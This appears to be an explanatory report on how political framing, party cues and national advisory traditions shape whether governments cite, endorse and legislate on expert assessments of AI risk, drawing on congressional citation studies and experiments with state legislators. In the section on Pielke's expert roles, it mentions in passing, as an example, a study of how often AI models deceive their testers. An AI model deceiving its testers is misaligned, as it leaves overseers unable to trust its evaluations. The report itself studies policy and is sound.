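# How political framing affects whether governments trust and adopt expert assessments of AI risk

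## What it means for a government to take up an expert assessment of AI risk

Governments deciding what to do about artificial intelligence (AI) rely on specialists to judge how dangerous it is. An expert assessment is a judgement of how likely or how severe a risk from AI is, usually given in a report, testimony or a joint statement. Some assessments come from advisory bodies, which are commissions, panels and institutes that governments set up. Others come from think tanks, which are policy research organisations outside government, some with an ideological leaning, or from scientists who publish an open letter. In every case the authors have to choose which aspects of the danger to stress, and readers look for signs of whose side they are on.

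Three documents show how much those choices can differ, although each treats AI as a grave danger that governments must deal with. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. This is the language of existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Peter Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, cited chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the reason for renaming the government's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Leo XIV (2026) focused on human dignity in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical as pope. He wrote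 that AI “demands to be disarmed” (quoted in The Irish Times, 2026) and blamed corporate “idolatry of profit” for the way it is developing. Both the scientists and the pope compared AI to nuclear weapons, the scientists to convey the size of the danger and the pope to recall the church's long campaign for disarmament. Kyle's version is clearly more useful to a defence ministry than the pope's.

### Frames, cues and suspected loyalties

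A frame is the choice of which aspect of an issue to stress. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, studied three frames in American AI policy: innovation (growth and productivity), ethics (bias, rights, accountability) and competition (losing a technological contest to China). Of 1,477 Twitter messages about AI that members of Congress posted between 2017 and 2019, 417 used the innovation frame, 413 the ethics frame and 187 the competition frame. An "AI safety" frame became popular only later, so these messages predate most warnings about extinction.

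Framing can also change who counts as an expert. Schiff points out that policymakers who see AI as a contest between nations may turn to military and economic specialists in closed meetings, while those who see it as an ethical problem may feel more pressure to listen to the public.

A party cue is a signal of where a party or its leaders stand, which people use instead of judging the matter themselves. If a president calls AI safety rules a brake on American industry, a loyal supporter who had no opinion about AI may form one. Perceived partisanship is the belief that a source favours one party, whether or not it does. People may distrust an even-handed report from a think tank because the think tank's staff once worked for one party's politicians.

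Bipartisan and non-partisan assessments are different, though people often use the two words interchangeably. A bipartisan assessment is one that members of both main parties made or backed, such as the report of a commission to which each party's leaders appointed half the members. A non-partisan assessment comes from people who act for no party and claim no party's support, such as a panel of a national academy of sciences. A bipartisan body has defenders in both parties when someone attacks its findings, but it depends on the parties being willing to work together. A non-partisan panel doesn't need that willingness, though politicians may then have no stake in defending it.

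### A ladder of uptake

Uptake is what a government does with an assessment, which is different from whether it trusts the assessment. Ministers may believe a warning but do nothing because acting would cost too much. They may also act on a warning they doubt because it supports a plan they already had.

Scholars who study how research is used have long treated uptake as a series of steps. *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) surveyed 1,129 Canadian social scientists on how far practitioners had taken up their work, using a scale of six stages: transmission, cognition, reference, effort, influence and application. The main barrier was at the first stage, where some researchers never passed their results on. For government uptake of AI risk assessments, a shorter scale is more useful, one that starts when a government cites an assessment and continues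 through its adoption into law to whether that law survives.

| Rung | What the government does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | An official or lawmaker quotes the assessment | Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read out the extinction statement in the European Parliament in September 2023 |
| Endorsement | The government adopts the judgement as its own | In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged a potential for catastrophic harm |
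| Institution or budget | The government creates a body or commits money | Britain launched its AI Safety Institute the same month |
| Binding law | Lawmakers impose duties that the state can enforce | California enacted transparency duties for developers of the most advanced AI in September 2025, after an expert group convened by its governor had recommended more transparency |
| Survival after a change of power | A new governing party keeps the measure | Labour, in office since July 2024, kept the institute that the Conservatives had set up |

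The highest level of uptake is the hardest to reach. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on the first day of his second term, which removed much of the legal basis for federal work on AI safety.

In the scale that Landry and colleagues used, each stage builds on the one below, but governments don't always follow this order. A president can found an institute without any law, and a legislature can pass a law without citing an expert. The lower stages are also ambiguous, because officials use research in different ways. In instrumental use, a finding leads to a decision that officials would not otherwise have made. In conceptual use, it changes how they understand a problem but not what they decide. In symbolic use, they cite it to justify a decision they have already made, as when a senator who has chosen to oppose a bill quotes a report in support. Citation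 counts, such as those researchers have compiled for think tanks and the US Congress, don't distinguish between these uses.

### How political systems obtain expertise

How much a frame or a suspicion of bias can damage an assessment depends partly on where people expect expert authority to come from. In *Civic Epistemologies*, Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and politics, uses the title phrase to mean the culturally specific ways in which a public expects the state's knowledge to be produced, tested and used. Her comparison of the United States, Britain and Germany is the standard starting point for studying them.

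*Judgment Under Siege* (Jasanoff 2005) argues that the authority of advice can rest on three "bodies": the body of knowledge, the person of the expert, and the committee or institution through which experts advise. American politics concentrates on the body of knowledge. Opponents of a regulation attack the science behind it as impure, and supporters defend it as sound. In August 2003 the White House budget office proposed to supervise outside review of the science that federal agencies rely on. The plan would have covered 200 or more draft documents a year, and the office justified it entirely in terms of scientific quality. About two-thirds of the 187 written responses were critical, and leading scientific organisations saw an attempt at political control. Jasanoff argues that the talk of good science hid a transfer of power from the agencies to the White House. She adds that claims of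 political capture of experts arise in American debates "with a regularity unheard of in other modern democracies".

British officials give more weight to an adviser's personal qualities, such as good judgement and a record of public service, and they trust people who have them to see what the public needs. The "mad cow" crisis of the 1990s exposed the weakness of this arrangement, when a narrow group of respected experts misjudged a problem too complex for them. German governments design committees to represent the interested parts of society, sometimes with the membership fixed by statute. Once every recognised viewpoint has a seat, the committee has little reason to listen to anyone outside it.

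Jasanoff's evidence comes from close study of fields such as chemicals and biotechnology, and she does not count capture claims by country. A review of her work, *Regulatory diversity* in Issues in Science and Technology, cautions that policymakers in all the jurisdictions she compared tried to use the authority of science to legitimize their own political line. The national styles differ in how politicians do this.

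The German risk researcher Ortwin Renn sorts governments' approaches to risk into four types. In the adversarial type, rival groups compete in an open forum and need formal scientific proof, because opponents can challenge any decision that lacks it. In the fiduciary type, a small circle of patrons decides on behalf of the common good. The public may submit its views but does not take part, and the patrons choose advisers for their prestige or connections. In the consensual type, influential figures also work in private, settling their differences before formal negotiation begins. The corporatist type is similar but has strict rules. Well-known experts sit with representatives of employers, unions, churches and other organised interests, and bargain within limits set by the science. No country fits any of the four types exactly.

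The United States comes closest to the adversarial type. It fits least well when AI risk is framed as a matter of national security, because much of that advice comes in secret from people the government already trusts, which is closer to the fiduciary type. Britain is the most fiduciary of the four systems compared here, but its AI Security Institute employs technical staff who test models, so the institute's standing depends on measurement as well as on its leaders' reputation.

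The European Union leans towards the corporatist type. To draft its code of practice for makers of general-purpose AI models, the Commission had independent academics chair a process with about a thousand participants from companies, civil society and universities. But each of the EU's 27 member states has its own tradition of expert advice, and companies lobby the EU much as they lobby Congress.

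China partly fits the consensual type, in that officials, academics and large firms settle much in private and then present a united front. Renn's scheme fits China worst, because it assumes that social groups have some independent standing, whereas the Communist Party can choose who takes part and close the discussion. Chinese authorities also often test a rule in one city or sector before extending it, which none of the four types describes.

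All these categories are also harder to apply to AI because many of the people who know most about the most advanced models work for the companies that build them. The heads of some of these companies also signed the extinction statement. A fiduciary system may treat such people as the obvious experts to consult, while in an adversarial system their opponents can easily accuse them of self-interest.

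Individual experts in any system can also choose their role. The American political scientist Roger Pielke distinguishes four roles using two questions, as a review in American Scientist explains. The first, about democracy, is whether scientists compete for influence like any other interest group or clarify the options for those who decide. The second, about science, is whether facts come first and policy follows or the two develop together. A pure scientist might publish a study of how often AI models deceive their testers and leave its use to others. A science arbiter answers a factual question from a ministry, such as whether a model could help an amateur make a pathogen. An issue advocate presses for one course of action. An honest broker lays out the full range of options, from licensing AI developers to leaving them alone, with the likely consequences of each.

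Pielke's *Making sense of science in policy and politics* describes a fifth role, the stealth issue advocate, who hides advocacy “behind a façade of science”. Experts who are seen as partisan are often, in effect, being accused of this. The accusation is easy to make about AI, where a technical finding and a call for regulation frequently appear in the same document, and an expert who sincerely means to act as an arbiter has no simple way to disprove it.

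### Separating the frame from everything else

The effect of a frame is the difference between what a government does with an assessment under one frame and what it would have done with the same assessment, at the same time, under another. Only one of these happens, so observers compare different times, places or documents. The content of the advice, who paid for it, what industry wants and who holds power also change across those comparisons.

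The renaming of the British institute shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of political framing. Between its launch in 2023 and February 2025, “security” replaced “safety” in its name. Over the same period, Labour replaced the Conservatives, an American administration hostile to talk of AI safety took office, and the British government tied its AI policy more closely to economic growth. The institute's remit may have changed too. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech (Fortune, 2025), while its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been security from the start. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Kyle said the work “won't change”, but Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was among those alarmed. If Hogarth and Kyle are right, little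 changed except the framing. But if the critics are right that the work changed too, the institute's survival is not evidence that the word “security” helped it.

Researchers have several ways around the problem, and each works best on a different part of the ladder. A field experiment randomly assigns messages to real officials, so any systematic difference in their behaviour must come from the message. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, did this with American state legislators and found that they engaged as readily with an ethical framing of AI policy as with an economic one. Such engagement is still below the first rung. Adam Zelizer, who described the method to the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, got closer to decisions by giving randomly chosen legislators information about real bills and seeing whether their positions changed.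 Field experiments can't test the effects of a national law or a change of government, because researchers can't assign either at random.

In a survey experiment, respondents read versions of a text that differ in one respect, such as a party label. This isolates the label's effect well, but it measures what people say on a questionnaire, and most respondents are members of the public, not ministers. Good designs also record people's views before the experiment can influence them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, first had respondents rate, on seven-point scales, whether AI is an opportunity or a risk, how predictable its consequences are, whether it needs regulation and whether their country should give up some sovereignty to solve global problems.

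Poll trends can show that opinion changed, and when, if the question and the population stay the same. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two polls that used the exact wording of the extinction statement. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. The gap could reflect the year or the kind of person asked, and the two figures alone are not enough to tell which. Even if comparable polls showed one party's voters growing less worried after their leaders dismissed the risk, they would not show whether the voters followed the leaders or both responded to something else.

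Statistical analysis of a single survey has a similar limit. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that support for legal rules depended largely on whether people thought existing regulation went far enough, and that politics mattered more among those who saw AI mainly as a risk. These associations do not show how the same people would respond if someone described AI to them differently.

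Only case studies examine whether governments take up expert assessments in their laws and institutions, because these are few and each has its own history. In later work on whether AI is becoming a partisan issue, Schiff combined a survey of 129 legislators in 44 American states with four case studies of debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Such case studies can trace who used which argument and when a party line appeared, and they can rule out some explanations, for instance when the votes were fixed before the expert report came out. But three states allow few comparisons, and Colorado and Idaho differ in many ways besides how their legislators talk about AI.

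## How party-aligned think tanks supply evidence to the US Congress

Citation is the weakest form of uptake, but it leaves a written record that researchers can count. Three studies by a group based mainly at Northwestern University counted the references in hundreds of thousands of US policy documents, on subjects from the minimum wage to vaccines. None is specifically about AI risk, but they describe the channels that experts on AI risk have since had to use.

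Scientific findings mostly reach governments second-hand, through organisations that select, summarise and reframe them. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) examined 81,163 policy documents cited by 105 federal, state and city bodies. When these bodies cited documents that contained no science, they mostly cited one another. For science-based documents, defined as those citing at least one scientific publication, they turned most often to think tanks, followed by other government bodies and then international organisations. Think tanks wrote close to 58% of the science-based documents that Congress cited.

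That makes think tanks the main outside supplier of policy documents, but not necessarily of expertise. The comparison leaves out scientific papers that committees cite directly and testimony from university researchers. Some lawmakers also say they would rather hear from academics.

Kim and colleagues also classified 72 of the think tanks as left-leaning, 49 as right-leaning and 104 as non-ideological. They relied first on the positions that organisations took on bills in Congress between 2005 and 2016, then on membership of a conservative network of state think tanks, and then on keywords in mission statements. With these labels they could test whether a change in party control alters which think tanks committees cite. The table gives the results as odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

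| Type of think tank | House committees under Democrats, compared with Republicans | Senate committees under Democrats, compared with Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | Odds of citing one about 51% higher | About 38% higher |
| Non-ideological | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Right-leaning | About 20% lower | No clear difference |

Committees prefer aligned think tanks, most clearly in the House. In the Senate, Republican control brought right-leaning think tanks no measurable benefit. The estimates control for broad policy topics and trends over time, but they don't explain the preference. Committee staff may trust their allies more, or the allies may have written more about whatever the majority wants to discuss.

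### How much science each party cites

The largest comparison of how the two parties use science is *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, published in *Science* in April 2025. It covers 49,345 congressional committee documents (reports since 1995 and hearings since 2001) and 191,118 documents that 121 ideological think tanks published after 1999. Furnas, LaPira and Wang matched 424,199 references in these documents to a catalogue of scientific publications.

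Both parties cite more science than they used to, and the share of American policy documents with at least one scientific reference rose from under 20% in 1995 to more than 35% in 2020. But the odds of citing science were nearly 1.8 times as high for committees under Democratic control as for those under Republican control, and more than five times as high for left-leaning think tanks as for right-leaning ones. *Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2024), an earlier draft, labels both figures as odds ratios in its charts, so the gaps are smaller as percentages of documents. If 10% of one side's documents cited science, odds 1.8 times as high would mean about 17% for the other side, and odds five times as high would mean about 36%.

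Democratic committees cited detectably more science than Republican committees in 20 of 23 scientific fields and 15 of 17 issue areas. Left-leaning think tanks cited detectably more than right-leaning ones in all 23 fields and all 17 issue areas.

Democratic and Republican committees might differ for reasons unrelated to party, so Furnas and colleagues also followed 80 committees through 13 two-year Congresses. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited science an average of 196 more times in the next term than it would otherwise have done (0.58 standard deviations). They found no similar jump in the Congresses before the switch, which makes it less likely that citations were already rising for another reason. This is the study's best evidence that party control matters. But it rests on fewer separate events than the number of committees suggests, because all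 of a chamber's committees change hands together, and Democrats took the House from Republicans only twice in the period, in 2007 and 2019.

The effect was strongest in the House and in the records of committee meetings, which are mainly hearing transcripts and witnesses' prepared statements. Since the majority chooses most of the witnesses, part of the gap probably reflects whom each party invites. An AI risk expert whom the majority does not invite loses the easiest way into the committee's record.

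The parties differ much less in the quality of the science they cite. Of the papers that only Democratic committees cited, 48% were in the top 5% of their field and year by scientific citations, compared with 44% of those that only Republican committees cited. The figures were 44% for left-leaning think tanks and 38% for right-leaning ones.

### Testing whether the parties share evidence

Two parties could cite science at different rates and still rely on the same findings. In practice they seldom do: both sides cited only 5 to 6% of the papers. That figure exaggerates the division, because a paper with a single citation cannot have one from each side. Furnas and colleagues therefore estimated how much sharing to expect if party made no difference, using a method called a permutation test:

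1. List every citation with two facts, the paper and the side that cited it.
2. Count the share of papers with citations from both sides.
3. Shuffle the party labels at random among the citations. Each paper keeps its number of citations and each side keeps its total, but any connection between party and paper disappears.
4. Count the shared papers again, and repeat the shuffle to find the share that chance alone would produce.

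As a simplification, suppose that partisanship has no effect on which papers each party cites, and that a share *p* of all citations is Democratic and the rest are Republican. If a paper has *n* citations, the probability that all of them are Democratic is *p*ⁿ, and the probability that all are Republican is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability that both parties cite it is therefore 1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 2, this is 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48, so about half of the papers with two citations would look partisan because only one party cited them. The probability that both parties cite a paper rises to 0.72 for three citations and 0.91 for five.

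The actual overlap was well below what chance would produce. Among papers with at least two citations from congressional committees, both parties cited 31.1%, against an expected 58.7%. For think tanks the share was 20.5%, against an expected 50.6%. In Congress the observed rate reached the expected one only among papers with 14 or more citations, which are about one in a thousand. Among think tanks it levelled off below 70% of the expected rate. The overlap stayed fairly stable over the 25 years, so the separation predates the recent rise in polarization.

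The test treats every citation as a separate choice, but an institute that writes ten reports on one subject may reuse the same references in all of them. This reuse would produce clusters of one-sided citations even if nobody avoided the other side's evidence, and the test cannot distinguish it from partisanship.

Differing agendas could also explain the low overlap in citations. The House Energy and Commerce Committee was much more likely to cite research on abortion, drunk driving and youth e-cigarette use under Democrats, and leaned towards research on health insurance costs, opioids and air pollution under Republicans. To allow for this, Furnas and colleagues paired documents from opposite sides that had nearly identical titles, and the overlap stayed about as low. In one pair, on the minimum wage, the left-of-centre Urban Institute cited several papers on how a higher wage affects the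 distribution of income, while the right-of-centre Employment Policies Institute cited almost only papers on employment and labour supply. Of the 62 papers the two documents cited, only one appeared in both.

That example shows how a frame can affect which evidence a reader sees. Each institute wrote about a different consequence of the same policy, so neither had to misreport a finding. The same could happen with AI. A report about bias in hiring software and a report about competition with China could both summarize the research accurately and still share hardly any references, and a committee that read only one would miss the evidence in the other.

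### Trust as a possible explanation

Furnas and colleagues surveyed roughly 3,500 people who work in or around government, including congressional staff, officials, lobbyists, political journalists and judges. Among the Democrats, 96.0% trusted scientists partially or completely to create unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 63.7% of the Republicans. The gap was wider for complete trust, at 44.1% compared with 9.9%. In both parties, these professionals trusted scientists more than their party's likely voters did, so polls of the public understate how much the people who draft policy trust scientists.

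In the same survey, 61.2% of the Democrats rated the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine "very trustworthy" on public policy, compared with 22.8% of the Republicans. For the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the figures were 40.7% and 8.2%. The National Academies are about as close as the United States comes to a standing non-partisan source of expert advice, so the first gap suggests that a non-partisan label may not be enough to secure trust. The survey measured attitudes at one time and did not connect them to what each respondent later cited, so it supports, but does not prove, the idea that trust partly explains which sources they cite.

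Furnas and colleagues tested other explanations for the gap between the parties. In a preliminary analysis of hearing witnesses, Republicans did not rely more on people from outside universities and research organisations, which is evidence against the idea that they replace science with other expertise. The gap was also similar on highly politicised and less politicised issues, which counts against the idea that Republicans use hearings more for show. The researchers could not rule out that scientists, most of whom vote Democratic, study questions that interest Democrats and so give them more to cite.

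Lawmakers who cite less science may still support it. Furnas, Fishman and colleagues (2025) report in *Partisan disparities in the funding of science in the United States* that Republican lawmakers consistently gave science robust federal funding, often more than Democrats did. That history may no longer be a good guide. Furnas called the current administration's stance "a pretty stark departure" from it in Northwestern Engineering's *Study Finds Republicans Fund Science More Than Democrats* (2025).

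Sceptical readers could raise the same suspicion about the April 2025 study. Its funders included Data for Progress, a progressive think tank and polling firm, and Tides Advocacy, which supports progressive causes. The funding is not evidence that the results are wrong, and the data and code are public, but critics use details like this to dismiss findings without examining them.

### The small body of science that both parties cite

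In *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) studied the papers that both sides cited. They pooled citations from Congress and the think tanks, so their percentages are not comparable with the earlier ones. They found that 6.70% of the papers were cited by both sides, compared with the 14.08% expected by chance.

On average, scientists had cited the papers shared by both sides 63 times as often as other papers from the same field and year, compared with about 35 times for papers that only one side cited. The shared papers are also older and less likely to be preprints, which have not yet been peer reviewed. Furnas and Wang see this as consistent with the two parties converging on research only after evidence has built up.

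Research cited by both parties is concentrated in subjects such as taxation, markets, health insurance and drug prices, and is sparse on environmental governance, race and gender. In Northwestern University's *Bipartisan-cited science is powerful but rare*, Furnas gave tax policy as a case where the parties have different goals but cite some of the same economists. In economics, energy research and pharmacology, the overlap in citations is roughly half what chance would produce. In computer science, the field that includes most AI research, it is only 20 to 25% of what chance would produce.

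Think tanks may gain from citing research that both sides use. Other policy documents cited a think tank's report 36.9% more often if the report drew on such papers, after adjustment for think tank, year, topic and number of papers cited. The difference was 65.0% for right-leaning think tanks and 25.6% for left-leaning ones. Perhaps references that the other side recognises make a report more credible. But a thorough report would probably cite the standard papers and attract more readers anyway, and the study does not separate the two explanations.

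### Separate networks and the organisations between them

Think tanks also cite one another. Kim and colleagues analyzed 51,704 of these citations and found that left-leaning think tanks cited each other about ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, while right-leaning think tanks cited each other a little more than twice as often as they cited left-leaning ones. Some of that difference may be because there are more left-leaning think tanks to cite.

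The trend is harder to explain that way. Over the two decades to 2021, left-leaning think tanks steadily directed more of their citations to their own side, while right-leaning ones showed no clear trend in citing their own side and cited the left slightly more. The overall rise in polarization remained almost the same when Kim and colleagues left out organisations new to the database. Left-leaning think tanks, which cited more science in the April 2025 study, have therefore also become the more closed network, so a large number of scientific references does not mean that an organisation listens to its opponents.

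Citing science is nevertheless linked with less ideological segregation. When two documents both cited scientific papers, the odds that they came from the same ideological camp were about 22% lower than for other citations, even within a single think tank's output. The pattern was stronger when the papers were more influential among scientists. Both sides were citing more work from non-ideological organisations, rather than more of each other's work. These organisations included the National Bureau of Economic Research and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the government.

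Kim and colleagues state that this is a correlation. Citing science may draw authors towards common ground, or less divisive subjects may attract more scientific work. Adding references to a report on AI extinction risk therefore might not help a think tank reach readers in the other party. Exceptions to the pattern included some documents on conflict, war and peace. This is a reason for caution in applying it to AI, which American politicians often treat as a national security issue.

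### How far the findings apply to AI risk

The documents in all three studies stop in 2021 or shortly before. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and the extinction statement followed in May 2023, so the studies contain almost none of the expert assessments of advanced AI that governments now receive. The Journalist's Resource's *Study reveals stark divide in how Democrats and Republicans cite science* also quotes a survey of 31,062 American adults in which the share with high trust in scientists fell from 58% in 2020 to 36% in 2025, and from 54% to 26% among Republicans. Today's divisions could therefore be deeper than those in the citation data, although AI was not yet a settled party issue in 2021 and need not follow the pattern of climate change.

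The choice of think tanks matters even more, because the April 2025 study left out centrist and non-ideological ones, which produce much of the American work on AI risk. Kim and colleagues classify RAND, the Center for a New American Security, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace as non-ideological, along with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, and Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work. The fivefold gap between left and right is therefore weak evidence of how Congress treats these organisations. The finding that non-ideological think tanks fare about equally under either party is more relevant, and more encouraging for them.

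But the labels come from past votes and mission statements, and politicians form their own views of a think tank's politics. The same list puts the American Enterprise Institute, which many in Washington regard as conservative, among the non-ideological think tanks, and Brookings, which many regard as centrist, on the left. RAND was labelled neutral but still faced a later dispute over its part in AI policy. Perceived partisanship can change within months, and a classification based largely on bills from 2005 to 2016 will not reflect such changes.

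Another difficulty is that the papers both parties cite tend to be older, peer-reviewed and standard in their field. Much research on the risks of advanced AI appears first as preprints or company reports, and the models it describes may be out of date before a journal could publish it. If the parties agree on evidence only after it has accumulated for years, that process is poorly suited to AI. The low rate of shared citations in computer science is consistent with this, though the category also includes subjects unrelated to AI risk.

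A citation also does not show that anyone was persuaded. Furnas told Kellogg Insight in *Divided in Politics, United in Science?* (2026) that one side may sometimes cite a paper favourably and the other unfavourably.

The comparisons between the parties also leave out state legislatures, where much American AI law has been made. Matthew Motta, a health policy researcher at Boston University who was not involved in the research, told The Journalist's Resource that the main obstacle to repeating it there is a lack of comparable data. Researchers have had to approach state lawmakers directly to learn how they respond to expertise.

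## What American lawmakers respond to when experts write to them about AI

In late 2021 the political scientists Schiff and Schiff emailed every state legislator in the United States, about 7,300 people, in partnership with a non-partisan think tank that works on AI. They randomly assigned each legislator one of six versions of the message, all of which included an invitation to a webinar on AI for state legislators that December.

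Some messages told a story, others gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the control messages only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each kind came in an ethical frame, about AI's effects on people and society, and a competition frame, about the economy and rivalry between countries. One ethical story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. A story in the competition frame described the growing contest between the United States and China.

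Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the material, clicked to register for the webinar or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control and stories raised it by 34%, but the difference between the two is too small to show that stories work better. The ethical and competition frames did equally well in both parties.

Both percentages are relative to the control group, so the absolute increase could still be small. If 50 in every 1,000 control offices had engaged, for example, the figures would be 64 for expert information and 67 for stories. The links themselves may also explain some of the increase, since people are probably more likely to click on a fact sheet or a story about an arrest than on an organisation's home page.

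The framing result suggests that a think tank writing to state legislators in 2021 lost no readers by stressing harm instead of growth. But the competition frame combined economics and geopolitics, which are separate frames in Schiff's study of Congress, so one could have attracted readers while the other put them off. Neither frame was about extinction or loss of human control. The sender was always the same non-partisan organisation, so the experiment did not test how legislators respond when they suspect the sender of taking sides.

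Clicking on a link or attending a webinar does not commit a legislator to anything, and an aide may well have done the clicking. Offices in well-staffed legislatures responded much more than those in legislatures that meet for a month or two a year, although the short-session legislatures probably need outside expertise more. Offices in states that had not yet passed any AI law also responded more.

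Other email trials suggest that the choice of recipient and the subject line can matter a good deal. Penn State's *Advancing the relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis* describes four randomised trials that sent fact sheets on subjects such as COVID-19 and police violence to state legislators and to state and federal staff. Putting the legislator's name or district in the subject line, and choosing recipients by committee, most often improved engagement. The prevalence of a problem in the recipient's state made little difference.

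Lawmakers may not take up in public the same things they read in private. Schiff also compared Congress's tweets about AI with roughly 4.9 million from the public, to see whether a rise in public attention predicted a later rise in Congress. It did for AI in general and for AI as a source of innovation. Public discussion of AI's ethical side did not predict a later rise, although the public discussed ethics more than international competition. The method can show which group's attention moved first, but it is weak evidence that one caused the other.

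Stories may also attract attention without winning support. *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that narrative messages could undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies. An AI safety group that tells a frightening story to get its email opened could run the same risk.

### Whether information changes positions on bills

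*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) tested whether information affects legislators' decisions. Zelizer ran the experiment while working as an intern for a state legislature's veterans caucus, a bipartisan group of members interested in veterans' affairs. Zelizer wrote one-page reports on 16 pending bills, each covering the current law, the problem, the proposed solution and the cost. For each of 76 legislators, Zelizer picked four of the bills at random and explained them in a private meeting of about 15 minutes.

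The measure was cosponsorship, a legislator's public declaration of support for a colleague's bill. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills that Zelizer had explained to them and 8.1% of the others. The effect was almost the same for bills that reached a floor vote. Every member presumably knew about those bills, so the briefings seem to have done more than make legislators aware that a bill existed.

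One bill contained a serious drafting error, and the briefings on it were critical. The sponsor corrected the error before the vote, and 93% of the legislators who had not heard about it from Zelizer voted for the bill. Support was 17 percentage points lower among those Zelizer had told. This is the experiment's only direct evidence that information changed votes, and it comes from a single bill that Zelizer singled out afterwards. It does suggest that legislators were responding to the content of the briefings, since a friendly visit from the caucus would have been more likely to raise support.

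The briefings worked mainly on legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's bills. Among those with an average record of support, the cosponsorship rate was 10.7% with a briefing and 5.1% without. Briefings hardly changed the rate among those who rarely backed the sponsor. Zelizer points out that better information can increase polarization because it helps legislators find the position that suits their existing views. A briefing on AI risk might likewise persuade undecided sympathisers but not sceptics.

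In another of Zelizer's experiments, a bipartisan caucus of first-term legislators discussed randomly selected bills at its meetings. On bills the caucus did not discuss, legislators were less willing to support a sponsor from the other party than one from their own, even when the two sponsors were equally close to them ideologically. Discussion nearly eliminated this gap. Some apparent party loyalty may therefore be uncertainty, with legislators relying on the sponsor's party when they know little else about a bill.

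Information also spreads between colleagues. Legislators in this state shared office suites, and Zelizer told the Niskanen Center that a briefing affected the office-mate about 60% as much as the legislator who received it. In the same programme, the political scientist Christian Fong said that when a member of Congress joined a committee mid-session, colleagues who often cosponsored that member's bills began to vote with the member about four more times per session on the committee's subjects. An expert who convinces one trusted member of a technology committee may reach several others this way.

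Veterans' bills are an easy case, however. Zelizer deliberately chose a subject with broad support in both parties, and none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans. On AI, legislators hear from technology companies, civil rights groups and trade associations, so one more briefing would probably have less influence. Zelizer also expects a briefing's influence to spread much less between office-mates on contested issues.

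### Whom lawmakers want to hear from

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey on AI that followed up on the email experiment. The researchers invited 7,355 state legislators to take it in December 2021. Only 129 (about 2%) responded, none of them from California or Texas. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators, and the Democratic results are based on only about 43 people.

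The survey asked legislators to rank seven kinds of adviser by how important it was for policymakers to listen to them on AI.

| Adviser | Party that ranked it higher on AI policy in general |
|---|---|
| Private companies | Republicans, by a full standard deviation |
| Members of the public | Republicans |
| International bodies, such as the United Nations or the EU | Democrats |
| Academic researchers and think tanks | Democrats (second on average, compared with third) |
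| Federal government | Democrats, though the difference could be chance |
| Civil society and advocacy groups | No difference reported |
| The media | No difference reported |

The gap between the parties over academics and think tanks disappeared when the question named a subject. On average, legislators in both parties ranked them second on the ethical and social effects of AI and third on national security and economic competitiveness. So both parties seem to have been similarly open to experts under either frame, as long as the experts addressed a particular problem.

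The survey included so few Democrats, though, that it could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also put academic researchers and think tanks in one category. Because congressional committees tend to cite think tanks aligned with the majority, a Republican and a Democrat who both ranked that category second may have been thinking of different advisers.

The parties agreed more about the dangers of AI than about what to do. When asked whether its social and ethical risks were a major concern or would be easy to address, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans chose major concern. Overall, 65% wanted to start regulating immediately, with no clear difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans favoured lighter oversight. They were also 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support expanding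 the government's own capacity and expertise in AI, which bodies that assess AI risk depend on.

Agreement between the parties about risk also depended on how AI was used. Among Democrats, 65% thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits, compared with 29% of Republicans. For police use of AI, the figures were 51% and 18%. The parties hardly differed on self-driving cars or on personalised recommendations, such as those on social media. Both parties may therefore welcome a warning about AI in general but divide over a report on military AI, even if the same experts wrote both.

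### How an AI bill becomes a party dispute

Jacobson and colleagues identify four triggers that can turn a new issue into a conflict between parties. The first is how the problem is defined. Legislators divide less over software that nobody can inspect than over software that discriminates by race. The second is the choice of policy tool, because Republicans who accept a duty to notify the public may oppose more extensive regulation. The third is which stakeholders are involved, since a bill that pits civil rights groups against business encourages each party to back its usual allies. The fourth is the policy area a bill is placed in, because the parties have long fought over areas such as policing.

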